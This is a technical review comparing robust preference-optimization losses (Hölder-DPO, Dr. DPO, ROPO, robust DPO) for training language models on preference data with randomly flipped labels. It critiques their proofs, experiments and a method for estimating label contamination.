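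Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that robust DPO tolerates noise only when c equals the flip rate, and conservative DPO only when c = 0.5. The second case is of no practical use because the smoothed label then treats both responses as equally likely to be preferred. The loss is lowest when every margin is zero, which leaves the policy's preferences the same as the reference model's.

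### Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, derive Dr. DPO by reweighting the dataset. Their loss is

L = −β′ log E[σ^(1/β′)],

where E is an average over the training pairs and β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. They suggest β′ = 1 as a default. As β′ goes to infinity, the loss becomes DPO's.

They present this as distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model against the worst dataset within some distance of the observed one. But their formula maximises the average of log σ over nearby datasets, which gives the most favourable reweighting and so discounts improbable labels. A worst-case reweighting would instead emphasise the pairs that the policy fits worst, including flipped ones.

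Differentiating the loss gives a gradient weight of

σ^(1/β′) · (1 − σ) / E[σ^(1/β′)].

The denominator is the same for every pair, and a tiny share of flipped pairs hardly affects it. The numerator goes to zero as σ does. Wu and colleagues report the same weight and say its first factor reduces the impact of incorrect pairs, but they don't analyse the influence function.

The proof by Fujisawa and colleagues starts from the correct gradient, with the denominator averaged over the whole contaminated dataset. As the share of flips goes to zero, the denominator should become an average over clean pairs, but in their Theorem 9 it is an average over flipped pairs only. When all the flipped pairs become improbable, that denominator goes to zero along with the numerator. Any quantity divided by its own average has an average of 1, so the discount cannot appear in this formula. If all flipped pairs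 are alike, the factor is exactly 1 and Dr. DPO appears to have the same weight as DPO, as the proof concludes.

The earlier argument for the loss in the Hölder-DPO code gives the correct influence. At the minimum on clean data, the average of σ^(1/β′)(1 − σ)∇g is zero, so small changes in the denominator have no effect, and the influence goes to zero as σ does.

The earlier one-parameter example, in which the flipped labels have a margin of −kθ, shows the difference. The table uses β′ = 2 because at the default value the loss has no finite minimum in this example.

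| k | DPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 31.2 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 62.5 | 0.0004 |

Each entry is the fall in θ per unit of contamination. At k = 10, the formula in Theorem 9 gives 361 for Dr. DPO instead of 0.0004. If 0.1 per cent of the pairs were flipped in this way, the formula predicts that θ would fall by 0.36, but it would actually fall by less than a millionth.

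Theorem 3's conclusion about Dr. DPO is therefore wrong for the objective printed there. In practice, however, training uses small batches. If the denominator is an average over the batch, a batch with a single pair always gives a factor of 1, which is plain DPO. In larger batches, the discount returns if the batch contains some pairs to which the policy assigns high probability.

### What Dr. DPO has in common with older losses

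The logarithm in Dr. DPO doesn't change which policy is best, so minimising the loss over a whole dataset is the same as maximising the average of σ^(1/β′). That is also what the generalised cross-entropy loss does. This loss comes from work on classifiers with noisy labels and has the form

(1 − σ^q)/q, with 0 < q ≤ 1.

The generalised cross-entropy loss has gradient weight σ^q(1 − σ), which goes to zero with σ for any positive q. It becomes the DPO loss as q goes to zero, and at q = 1 it is the sigmoid loss, 1 − σ. Dr. DPO has the same minimisers as this loss with q = 1/β′. At its default setting, β′ = 1, it therefore has the same minimisers as the sigmoid loss, which tolerates random flips exactly because it is symmetric.

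Hölder-DPO is closely related to generalised cross-entropy. For γ above 1, its weight σ^γ(1 − σ)² is the generalised cross-entropy weight with q = γ − 1, multiplied by σ(1 − σ). This extra factor is the same for a label and its opposite, so both losses exaggerate preferences in the same way. Under generalised cross-entropy, the fitted log-odds are the true log-odds divided by 1 − q. At q = 0.5, a comparison on which annotators split 80 to 20 therefore gets a fitted probability of 0.94, the same as under Hölder-DPO at γ = 1.5.

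Values of β′ below 1 correspond to q above 1 and create the same kind of false minimum as γ above 2. Wu and colleagues mention β′ = 0.5 as a conservative choice for noisy data and illustrate the method with β′ = 0.1. In their example, a clean pair with a log σ of −0.1 and a flipped pair with a log σ of −1.0 get reweighting factors of about 2 and 0, respectively. At the default of β′ = 1, the factors would be 1.42 and 0.58. Because the factor 1 − σ is larger for the flipped pair, that pair would still have 2.7 times the gradient weight of the clean one, compared with 6.6 times under DPO.

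For q below 1, generalised cross-entropy isn't exactly symmetric, but the gap is limited. The losses on a label and its opposite add up to a value that varies by at most (2^(1−q) − 1)/q. Under uniform flips, the policy learned from noisy data therefore has a clean loss at most

ε/(1 − 2ε) · (2^(1−q) − 1)/q

above the best possible. For ε = 0.2 and q = 0.7 this is 0.11, on a loss that runs from 0 to 1.43. The bound is zero at q = 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero, where DPO is.

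Wu and colleagues' results suggest caution about these guarantees. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on HH-RLHF and measured how often it ranked test pairs as labelled. When they flipped 40 per cent of the training labels, accuracy fell from 63.6 to 55.2 per cent for DPO, from 64.4 to 57.1 for robust DPO and from 66.2 to 58.8 for Dr. DPO. Dr. DPO was the most accurate throughout, but it lost 7.4 points, almost as many as DPO's 8.4. Most of its lead existed before they flipped any labels. They attribute that lead to mislabelled pairs in the original data, which is plausible, though a different effective step size or stronger fitting of easy pairs could also contribute.

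### ROPO keeps a quarter of the weight

Liang and colleagues built their loss from the gradient weight backwards. They wanted a weight that falls when the policy strongly disagrees with a label, and chose

4α/(1 + α)² · (1 − σ)(1 + ασ), with α ≥ 1.

Integrating this gives a mixture of the DPO loss and the sigmoid loss, in which the sigmoid loss has α times the coefficient of the DPO loss. The leading factor sets the largest weight to 1. At α = 14, the value in the main ROPO experiments, the weight peaks at a fitted probability of 0.46 and falls to 0.25 for an extreme flipped pair. So the full ROPO loss doesn't redescend, although its sigmoid part does.

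The next table compares the losses by dividing each weight by its value at σ = 0.5, where every pair starts.

| Fitted probability σ | DPO | ROPO, α = 14 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 0.0001 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.0004 | 0.0000002 |

Liang and colleagues deliberately kept some of the DPO loss. They argue that it gives softer probabilities, which might protect minority views, and that its larger weights on mistakes help when the data are clean. Their theorem covers only the sigmoid part, which tolerates random flips as other symmetric losses do.

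ROPO also alternates training with filtering. After each round, it drops the pairs with the highest losses (the top 20 per cent in the main experiments), so any flipped pairs among them do not directly affect the next round. This filtering resembles the biweight's sharp cutoff more than a gradual reduction in weight. ROPO then generates new responses to the prompts in the dropped pairs and adds some of the new pairs to the data.

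An ablation separates the loss from the filtering. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| ROPO loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |

These are win rates in per cent. The new loss lowers the win rate by 1.4 points on the original data and raises it by 3.7 points at 40 per cent flips. Filtering then adds 1.7 points. The paper calls filtering the most effective component, but in this table changing the loss raises the win rate more once flips are present. The DPO figure without added flips comes from a previously published model rather than a new training run, so the comparison in that column is less direct.

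### Bounded losses in general

A quick way to recognise other candidates is to check whether the loss is bounded. If a loss rises steadily as the margin falls and its gradient weight approaches a positive limit, the loss grows without bound. So if such a loss is bounded and its weight has a limit, that limit must be zero.

Generalised preference optimization replaces DPO's logistic function with other convex functions of the margin, and a convex function can't produce a redescending loss. A bounded function can produce one. Examples are the Savage loss, which is Hölder-DPO at γ = 1, and the sigmoid loss that Nishimori and colleagues used in SymPO. The SymPO theorems concern noise tolerance and policy improvement, and they don't require a symmetric loss to redescend.

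Symmetry and redescending are separate properties. The linear loss −g is symmetric because its values at g and −g add up to zero, but it weights every pair equally, however improbable the label. The Savage loss redescends but isn't symmetric. The sigmoid loss and Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 have both properties.

### The α-divergence

The α-divergence is another family that connects the Kullback–Leibler divergence to other distances through a power. *f-PO* (2024) applies it to preference pairs for language models and reports its best results with this family. DPO is the limit as α goes to 1. For a single recorded label without smoothing, the divergence between the label and the fitted probability is

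(1 − σ^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)), with 0 < α < 1.

This is again generalised cross-entropy with q = 1 − α, up to a constant factor. Its gradient weight is proportional to σ^(1−α)(1 − σ), so it also goes to zero for improbable labels. Label smoothing adds a term to the weight that is proportional to σ when σ is small, so that term vanishes too.

α-DPO, a method from ICLR 2026, brings the α-divergence to diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in many small steps. The usual starting point there is Diffusion-DPO. As *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) explains, Diffusion-DPO first writes the DPO loss for the whole sequence of steps. It then uses the convexity of the logistic loss to split this into a loss for each step, which gives an upper bound on the original objective. A redescending loss isn't convex in the margin, so this argument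 doesn't carry over. Applying a bounded loss to each step may still work well, but it needs a different justification.

Although both families use powers, the α-divergence is not a density power divergence. It depends on

∫ p^α f^(1−α),

where p is the data distribution and f the model. In the density power divergence, the term that combines data and model contains p without a power, so an average over observations can replace it. For continuous data, the α-divergence needs an estimate of p itself, as the Hellinger distance does.

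This difficulty disappears for a single yes/no label, since the recorded outcome has probability 1 and any power of 1 is 1. But minimizing the average divergence over single labels gives a different fitted probability from minimizing the divergence from the label frequencies. If annotators split 80 to 20 and α is 0.5, averaging over labels gives 0.94, while using the frequencies gives 0.8. The complete density power loss gives 0.8 in both cases, because its correction term makes it proper.

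### Is Hölder-DPO the first?

Other preference losses also have this property. Dr. DPO and the α-divergence loss in *f-PO*, both from 2024, use weights that vanish for improbable labels. ROPO had used the sigmoid loss, which has the same property, as a component earlier that year. Outside preference training, the γ-divergence method of Hung and colleagues discounted improbable yes/no labels in 2016.

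The claim is stronger if "provable" means that someone has stated and proved the property for a preference loss. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the loss under reweighting, and Liang and colleagues prove that their loss tolerates random flips, but neither paper derives an influence function. Fujisawa and colleagues derive one and explicitly require preference losses to be redescending. However, their proof has the gap described earlier, and the argument that repairs it for the loss in their code also proves the property for Dr. DPO.

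## Does the loss produce better models from noisy preference data?

Fujisawa and colleagues report that Hölder-DPO beat every other method they tested, on three datasets and with five base models. The evidence is encouraging but narrow. All the added flips are uniform and random, so we would expect good results from the loss's symmetry at γ = 2 even if redescending influence didn't help. The comparisons also use the same β for every method, and nobody outside the original team seems to have published a test of the loss.

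### Film reviews

In the most controlled experiment, a model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier scored the continuations. Fujisawa and colleagues took the first 20 tokens of each review in IMDb, a set of 25,000 strongly positive or negative reviews, as a prompt. For each prompt, GPT2-large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, wrote four continuations, which make six possible pairs. Scores from the classifier, SiEBERT, determined the preference labels, with the higher-scoring continuation in each pair labeled the winner.

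They dropped every pair whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, which left 12,000 pairs, 10,000 for training and 2,000 for evaluation. If they used every review, six pairs from each of 25,000 prompts would make 150,000, and the filter kept only 8 per cent. They flipped 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the training labels at random, trained a model with each loss, and had SiEBERT score new continuations of the evaluation prompts.

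Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every contamination ratio, and its reward fell only slightly as the ratio rose. It also had the highest reward when the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, varied from 0.25 to 1. With 40 per cent of labels flipped and the default γ = 2, its average reward was 0.942. The paper shows the other methods' rewards only as curves, with error bars for the standard deviation over ten random seeds.

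This dataset suits the loss unusually well. Before flipping, the labels always favor the continuation that SiEBERT scores higher, so there is no legitimate disagreement, and the filter has removed the near-ties. Every flipped label therefore contradicts a clear preference, as the tail contamination assumption describes. Human annotators probably make most of their mistakes on near-ties like those the filter removed.

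The competing methods' rewards levelled off early, while Hölder-DPO's were still rising late in training. Fujisawa and colleagues suggest that their loss is better at resisting overfitting to wrong labels. In a batch-size test in the paper's appendix, smaller batches gave higher rewards when the number of passes over the data was fixed. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of updates, which rose from about 100 at a batch size of 256 to 1,600 at 16.

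### Is DPO held back by its β?

DPO's early plateau has another possible explanation. If the clean labels always favour the better continuation and 40 per cent of them are flipped, the recorded labels favour it 60 per cent of the time. DPO's ideal margin is then log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β = 0.1, the policy reaches that margin once its odds of producing the better continuation rather than the worse one are 1.5^10, or about 58, times the reference model's. With 10 per cent flips, the factor would be 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. So at 40 per cent flips, DPO may rank the continuations correctly and still stop close to the reference model, which writes less positive text.

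Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 has no such stopping point, because its ideal margin is infinite for any β. The model can keep moving towards positive text throughout training, and its average reward rises as it does.

A developer could let DPO move the policy further from the reference model by lowering β. At 40 per cent flips, a β of about 0.018 would give DPO the same ideal shift as β = 0.1 gives at 10 per cent. Fujisawa and colleagues used β = 0.1 throughout, so their results show that Hölder-DPO is better at that setting, but not that it beats DPO with a β chosen for noisy data. The sentiment score also doesn't penalise drift from the reference model, which β is meant to limit.

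Tuning β might not close the whole gap, since a lower β also makes it easier for DPO to memorise wrong labels. In the digit-comparison test by Nishimori and colleagues, which had no reference model to constrain the network, the sigmoid loss still beat the logistic loss by 10.5 points with 40 per cent of labels flipped. Some of Hölder-DPO's lead probably comes from real robustness and some from weaker regularisation, but we can't determine from the IMDb results how much each contributes.

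### Chat responses

For dialogue, Fujisawa and colleagues used Golden HH, an edited version of Anthropic's HH dataset in which GPT-4's answers replace low-quality responses. It has 42,500 training and 2,310 test examples. They flipped between 0 and 40 per cent of the labels, then trained two small language models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (about 2.8 billion). A judge model compared each generated response with the preferred response in the test set, which is usually GPT-4's. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge chose the trained model's response.

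Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate for both models across the contamination ratios. With Phi-2, its win rate rose slightly above 50 per cent, which Fujisawa and colleagues describe as slightly outperforming GPT-4's responses. No other method exceeded 50 per cent with Phi-2.

The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but the appendix identifies it as GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-4.1 family. A win rate just over one half from that judge is weak evidence that a model of Phi-2's size writes better answers than GPT-4. Even with a perfect judge, sampling 2,310 prompts gives a standard error of about one percentage point. The comparison among the losses is more trustworthy than the comparison with GPT-4, because any bias in the judge affects all the losses, though not necessarily to the same extent.

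The generation settings may also affect the results. All the methods use a repetition penalty of 1.3 and forbid any four-token sequence from occurring twice. Policies that have moved far from their reference model sometimes repeat text in loops, and these settings would hide that fault. A loss that doesn't limit the margins could benefit most.

Flips in this dataset may also be easy to recognise. The description suggests that GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers and that the rejected ones are mostly originals. If so, a policy could learn to tell them apart by style alone, and a flipped pair would stand out because its label favours the wrong style. Once the policy has learned this pattern, Hölder-DPO can discount nearly all the flips together. Labels from people comparing two responses by the same model would seldom have such a simple pattern.

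A win rate with no added flips would help separate robustness from other advantages, and the Hölder-DPO paper includes that condition. It describes Hölder-DPO as consistently ahead, which suggests that the method leads there too. Some of its lead at 40 per cent may then have little to do with the flips. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, most of Dr. DPO's lead also existed before they flipped any labels. A lead with no added flips is also hard to reconcile with the Hölder-DPO paper's comment, on a separate data-cleaning experiment, that DPO can align models more effectively once the noise is gone.

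The error bars again show the standard deviation over "10 trials with different random seeds". Four losses, five contamination ratios and two models make 40 combinations, so training each ten times would take 400 runs. The authors report a training time of 24 hours and say they ran all experiments on a single GPU. At that rate, 400 runs would take more than a year. Either they used several GPUs in parallel, or the seeds changed only the generation of responses. In the latter case, the error bars omit the variation between training runs, which can be large when the labels are noisy.

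### Larger models and many languages

OASST1 is a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. Fujisawa and colleagues used a version with 18,000 messages in 35 languages. They flipped 40 per cent of the training labels and trained Ministral-8B and NeMo-12B, which have 8 and 12 billion parameters. To save memory, they stored the models at reduced precision and used low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

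| Loss | Win rate on Ministral-8B (%) | Win rate on NeMo-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hölder-DPO | 63.14 | 64.73 |
| Dr. DPO | 60.58 | 61.96 |
| DPO | 58.01 | 60.21 |
| Robust DPO | 57.37 | 59.92 |

Hölder-DPO's win rate is 5.1 points higher than DPO's on Ministral-8B and 4.5 points higher on NeMo-12B. It beats Dr. DPO by 2.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. The figures are the same in the paper's first public version, from May 2025, and in the later revision.

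These are the only results for the larger models, and they are reported without error bars or the number of test prompts. With 1,000 prompts, each win rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling alone, and the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 2.2 points if their errors were independent. The lead over Dr. DPO would then be little more than one standard error on either model, and the lead over DPO slightly more than two. Using the same prompts for every method usually makes the comparison more precise, but differences between training runs would make it less precise. The four losses finish in the same order on both models, which is some evidence that the ranking is not due to chance.

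The table also doesn't include results for the models before preference training. Both were already instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests, so they may have beaten many of the volunteers' answers from the start. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether Hölder-DPO improved the models by a few points more than DPO did, or whether DPO made them worse and Hölder-DPO did less damage. A developer would want to know which happened before deciding whether to train on a dataset this noisy at all.

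OASST1 is the most realistic of the three tests because people wrote and ranked its responses. Some of its labels are presumably wrong already. If 10 per cent were, randomly flipping 40 per cent of all labels would make 42 per cent wrong, so the existing errors hardly change the noise level. But people's mistakes are unlikely to be random, so the combined noise probably isn't purely random either.

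### How well were the rivals tuned?

Fujisawa and colleagues list one set of training settings for all the preference losses, including a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. For other settings, they refer to the TRL library's defaults and the DPO and Dr. DPO papers. The AdamW optimizer largely cancels constant differences in gradient size, which makes sharing a learning rate less unfair. Two of the competing losses also have settings of their own, which the list omits.

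Robust DPO needs an assumed flip rate c. With c near zero, it is almost the same as DPO and would offer no protection. With c = 0.4, the correct value for OASST1, every pair's gradient weight lies between 2 and 3. Correct and flipped labels then push in opposite directions with nearly equal force throughout training. The useful signal is the small difference between these large forces, which is right on average but noisy in a dataset of this size. Robust DPO scored slightly below DPO on both OASST1 models, which is consistent with either value of c, so these results are weak evidence of how the method performs at its best.

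Small batches may have been a less obvious handicap for Dr. DPO. Its weight for a pair depends on how the pair's fitted probability compares with the batch average. The experiments reached an effective batch size of 32 by accumulating gradients over eight groups of four pairs. An ordinary implementation would calculate Dr. DPO's average within each group of four rather than over all 32.

Dr. DPO suppresses flipped pairs less when it averages over small groups than when it averages over the whole dataset. Suppose that 40 per cent of the labels are flipped, flipped pairs have a fitted probability of 0.01, correct pairs have 0.99, and β′ is 1. With the average taken over the whole dataset, Dr. DPO multiplies a flipped pair's ordinary DPO weight by 0.017. In a group of four, the other three pairs are also flipped 6.4 per cent of the time, and the factor is then 1. The average factor over all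 possible groups of four is 0.087, about five times as large as with the whole dataset. Splitting the batch doesn't affect Hölder-DPO, which is a practical advantage, but a developer using Dr. DPO could remove that advantage with larger groups or a running average.

All three experiments also omit ROPO, the mixture of the DPO and sigmoid losses, and only the IMDb comparison includes conservative DPO. The most informative addition would be the sigmoid loss alone, which tolerates random flips exactly, like Hölder-DPO at γ = 2, and needs neither an assumed flip rate nor a batch average. If it did as well as Hölder-DPO, there would be little reason to prefer the more complicated loss for this kind of noise.

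### What the test of γ suggests

The authors also varied γ on IMDb with 40 per cent of the labels flipped. The right-hand column below, calculated from the gradient-weight formula, gives the weight of a flipped pair at a margin of −2 divided by that of a correct pair at a margin of 2.

| γ | Average reward | Flipped weight ÷ correct weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.942 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.945 | 0.02 |
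| 6 | 0.956 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | 0.947 | 0.000006 |

The reward improves most between γ = 1 and γ = 2, rising from 0.90 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The loss in the code redescends at both values, so redescending alone can't explain the improvement. The improvement is what one would expect if symmetry helps, because the loss is symmetric only at γ = 2. Redescending may still contribute, because the weight of an improbable label also falls faster at γ = 2.

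Above γ = 2, the rewards differ by at most 0.014, and the table has no error bars, so the peak at γ = 6 may be chance. The false minimum that the loss develops in this range doesn't seem to have hurt the results here. Only about five in eight labels are correct, but all 10,000 pairs concern the same trait, sentiment, so the correct majority can quickly move the model toward the right preference across all of them. Data with many unrelated kinds of preference would be a harder test.

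The authors used γ = 2 in every other experiment although it has the second-lowest reward in this table, so they don't appear to have chosen the default to make the loss look better.

### Tests by other groups

No other group seems to have published a comparison that includes Hölder-DPO, although one could easily have gone unnoticed in a paper about a different method. As of May 2026, the code repository of Fujisawa and colleagues still had a note that the code would be tidied up soon.

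Experiments on related losses gave similar results. In the language-model tests described earlier, the sigmoid loss, ROPO's loss without its filtering and Dr. DPO each beat DPO by 2.5 to 3.6 points at 40 per cent random flips. These numbers can't be used to rank the losses because the measures differ, and each team was testing its own method. Still, four teams found that giving improbable labels less weight helps when a large share of labels is flipped at random.

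The evidence is less clear when nobody adds flips. *PLC-DPO* introduces a method that decides during training whether to reinforce, reverse or neutralise each recorded preference. Its main experiment compares this method with eight others, none of them Hölder-DPO. Each method was used to train a model for one pass on UltraFeedback with the labels as recorded, and a judge compared the model's responses with those of a DPO model on seven sets of prompts. The table shows simple averages of the seven win rates in per cent, so 50 means no better than DPO. RE-PO estimates how likely each label is to be correct and weights the recorded and reversed preferences accordingly.

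| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | 50.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.8 | 51.1 | 47.4 |
| RE-PO | 53.4 | 51.3 | 44.0 |
| ROPO | 51.3 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 54.2 | 59.4 | 63.3 |

Dr. DPO is the method most similar to Hölder-DPO in this comparison, and it shows no consistent advantage over DPO. UltraFeedback already contains some bad labels, so even a method that helped only with noise could have improved the results. A lead at 40 per cent artificial flips may therefore be weak evidence of an advantage on ordinary preference data. ROPO does much better on two of the three models, but it also filters the data and adds newly generated responses, so it is hard to attribute the gains to its loss.

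The same work shows that the size of the gaps between methods depends heavily on the judge. It repeated some of the comparisons for Qwen2.5-7B with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. On Vicuna, a set of 80 questions, ROPO's win rate against DPO dropped from 71.9 to 55.0 per cent. On AlpacaEval 2, a larger set, PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO shrank from 2.4 points to 0.25, though the four methods that both judges assessed there kept their order. Hölder-DPO's lead over Dr. DPO on OASST1 is only 2.6 to 2.8 points and was measured with one small judge model, which had to assess answers in dozens of languages.

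*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* proposes a method that learns a weight for each pair from the policy's implied rewards. In one test on HH dialogues with randomly flipped labels, the learned weights separated correct from flipped pairs fairly well at 20 and 30 per cent flips. At 40 per cent, the implied rewards of the two groups overlapped more. Hölder-DPO relies on the same signal, because it can discount a flipped pair only if the policy gives that pair a lower margin than most correct ones. Similar overlap on ordinary dialogue would give many flipped pairs about the same weight as correct ones, even if the loss separates them well on filtered film reviews.

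The most important untested case in practice is noise that depends on the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* assumes that some comparisons are more likely to be flipped than others and proposes a loss for that situation. Testing Hölder-DPO with flips concentrated on close comparisons, or on pairs where the better answer is shorter, would show how well it works when the exact guarantee for uniform flips no longer applies.

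## Can the loss tell how many labels are wrong, and which ones?

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained policy's fitted probabilities to estimate what share of its training labels is wrong and to list the pairs most likely to be mislabelled. Neither step needs a set of trusted labels. In tests with artificial flips, most of the listed pairs really are flipped. The estimated share is less reliable, because their formula measures how much the fitted probabilities vary between pairs, and honest disagreement makes them vary too. So we can't simply accept their estimate that about a quarter of the Anthropic HH labels are wrong.

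### A scale factor for the clean share

The Hölder-DPO paper calls this method model extension. It comes from Kanamori and Fujisawa's *Robust estimation under heavy contamination using unnormalized models* (2015), the published version of their 2013 preprint on enlarged models. They multiply the model density f by a scale factor ξ and estimate ξ together with the model's other parameters. If a share ε of the data lies where f is almost zero, the rest contributes the clean density multiplied by 1 − ε. The best ξ is then about 1 − ε, so the contamination ratio ε is about 1 − ξ.

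Let A be the average of f^γ over the data and C the integral ∫ f^(1+γ). The density power score of the scaled model is

γξ^(1+γ)C − (1+γ)ξ^γA.

Its derivative with respect to ξ is γ(1+γ)ξ^(γ−1)(ξC − A), which is zero at ξ = A/C, the ratio h from the definition of the Hölder divergence. If a fifth of the observations are extreme outliers, A is about 0.8C, so the estimated contamination ratio, 1 − ξ, is about 0.2.

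The pseudo-spherical score can't provide this estimate because ξ cancels. The score divides A by C^(γ/(1+γ)), and scaling the model by ξ multiplies both by ξ^γ.

The method works well on data that suit it. In one example, Kanamori and Fujisawa drew 50 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on (0, 0) and replaced 20 per cent of them with widely scattered points centred on (10, 10). With γ = 0.1, they estimated a contamination ratio of 0.198 and a centre of (0.05, 0.11), whereas maximum likelihood put the centre at (2.70, 1.86). In a second example, a straight-line regression with an expected outlier ratio of 0.30, they estimated 0.265.

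The theory implies that on large clean datasets, the contamination estimate is exactly zero about half the time and slightly above zero otherwise, so a small positive estimate is not evidence of contamination.

The estimate is too low when the bad data resemble the good. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, show by how much. Let ρ be the average of f^γ over the contaminated data. With unlimited data and the correct model, the estimate is

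ε(1 − ρ/C).

It equals ε when ρ is zero, which the tail contamination assumption requires, and falls to zero when the bad data are as typical of the model as the good data.

### The detection algorithm

Hölder-DPO uses the estimated ratio, ε̂, to decide how many pairs to flag. A developer trains the policy with the loss, calculates ε̂ from the fitted probabilities of the training pairs, and flags that fraction of the pairs, starting with the lowest probabilities. With 10,000 pairs and an ε̂ of 0.24, the algorithm flags the 2,400 pairs whose recorded labels are least probable under the policy. Once the policy is trained, flagging takes one pass over the data and no gradients, so it needs much less computation than methods that calculate an influence function for each training example.

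The ranking of the pairs and the number flagged can each be wrong without the other. For example, if the policy ranks every flipped pair below every correct one but ε̂ is half the true ratio, the algorithm misses half the flips. If ε̂ is too high, the algorithm flags labels with a fitted probability above 0.5, because it doesn't require flagged pairs to be below that value.

The order can also depend on response length, since long responses can reach more extreme margins than short ones. A wrong label on two one-line answers may therefore rank as less suspicious than an equally wrong label on two long ones.

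### A correction that changes the formula

In Kanamori and Fujisawa's version for regression, the integral runs over every possible outcome for each input. For a yes/no label there are two outcomes, so the scale factor is

ξ = mean(σ^γ) / mean(σ^(1+γ) + (1 − σ)^(1+γ)).

Fujisawa and colleagues instead replace the integral with an average over the recorded labels, as they do in the loss. This removes the second term of the denominator and leaves mean(σ^γ)/mean(σ^(1+γ)), which is never below 1 because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power can't make it larger. The estimated contamination ratio would therefore never be above zero.

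Fujisawa and colleagues prove this themselves in an appendix and add a correction. They multiply the ratio by the mean fitted probability, which they prove keeps it between 0 and 1. They choose this factor because it comes from the model's own probabilities and doesn't need tuning by hand, but nothing in the divergence requires it. The corrected estimate is

ε̂ = 1 − mean(σ) · mean(σ^γ) / mean(σ^(1+γ)).

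(The paper prints the final step as the minimum of 0 and 1 − ξ, which would make every estimate zero. It should be the maximum.)

Putting everything over the same denominator gives

ε̂ = Cov(σ, σ^γ) / mean(σ^(1+γ)),

where Cov is the covariance over the training pairs. The numerator is zero when all the fitted probabilities are equal and grows as they spread out. So ε̂ measures the spread of the policy's scores, and there are no labels of known quality in the formula that could connect this spread to mistakes.

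Model extension gives the corrected formula if each fitted probability is divided by the sum of all of them. The results form a probability distribution over the training pairs, which the formula compares with the uniform distribution. Any unevenness in the scores then counts as contamination.

Several properties follow from the formula:

- If every fitted probability is 0 or 1, ε̂ is exactly the share of zeros. Fujisawa and colleagues use this case to check the correction. The result is the true contamination ratio if the zeros are the flipped pairs.
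- In an untrained policy every fitted probability is 0.5, so ε̂ is 0 however many labels are wrong.
- For a fixed set of scores, ε̂ never falls as γ rises, because the logarithm of mean(σ^t) is a convex function of t. As γ grows, ε̂ approaches 1 minus the mean score divided by the highest score.

### Honest disagreement counts as noise

Suppose 40 per cent of the labels in a dataset are flipped, and the policy gives correct labels a probability of 0.9 and flipped labels 0.1. At γ = 2, the means of σ, σ² and σ³ are 0.58, 0.49 and 0.438, so

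ε̂ = 1 − 0.58 · 0.49/0.438 = 0.35.

This is somewhat below the true ratio but a useful estimate.

Suppose no labels are flipped, but annotators split 70 to 30 on every comparison and the policy fits those probabilities perfectly. The recorded label has a fitted probability of 0.7 in 70 per cent of pairs and 0.3 in the rest. The means of this probability, its square and its cube are 0.58, 0.37 and 0.248, which gives an ε̂ of 0.135. The algorithm would therefore flag 13.5 per cent of the dataset as mislabelled, although all of the flagged labels would be real preferences of annotators in the minority.

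Training at γ = 2 makes this worse, because the loss then exaggerates preferences. In the ideal limit, the fitted probability goes to 1 for the majority's choice and 0 for the minority's, so ε̂ equals the share of labels that go against the majority, whatever the reason. That share is 0.30 here and exactly 0.40 in the first example.

The table compares three ways of calculating the estimate at γ = 2. The two middle columns use the corrected formula, the first with the true preference probabilities as scores and the second with the scores from ideal training at γ = 2. The last column uses the exact integral with the true probabilities.

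| How annotators split | Flipped labels | Corrected formula, true probabilities | Corrected formula, ideal training | Exact integral, true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 everywhere | 0 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 70–30 everywhere | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Half 99–1, half 60–40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Half 99–1, half 60–40 | 0.20, mostly on close comparisons | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

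In the last row, 5 per cent of the labels on clear comparisons and 35 per cent of those on close ones are flipped. The corrected formula gives 0.19, which is close to the true share, but it also gives 0.16 for the same comparisons without any flips. The exact integral gives zero when no labels are flipped. But it detects only a quarter of the flips in the last row, because flipped labels on close comparisons are nearly as probable as correct ones and the integral gives close comparisons less weight.

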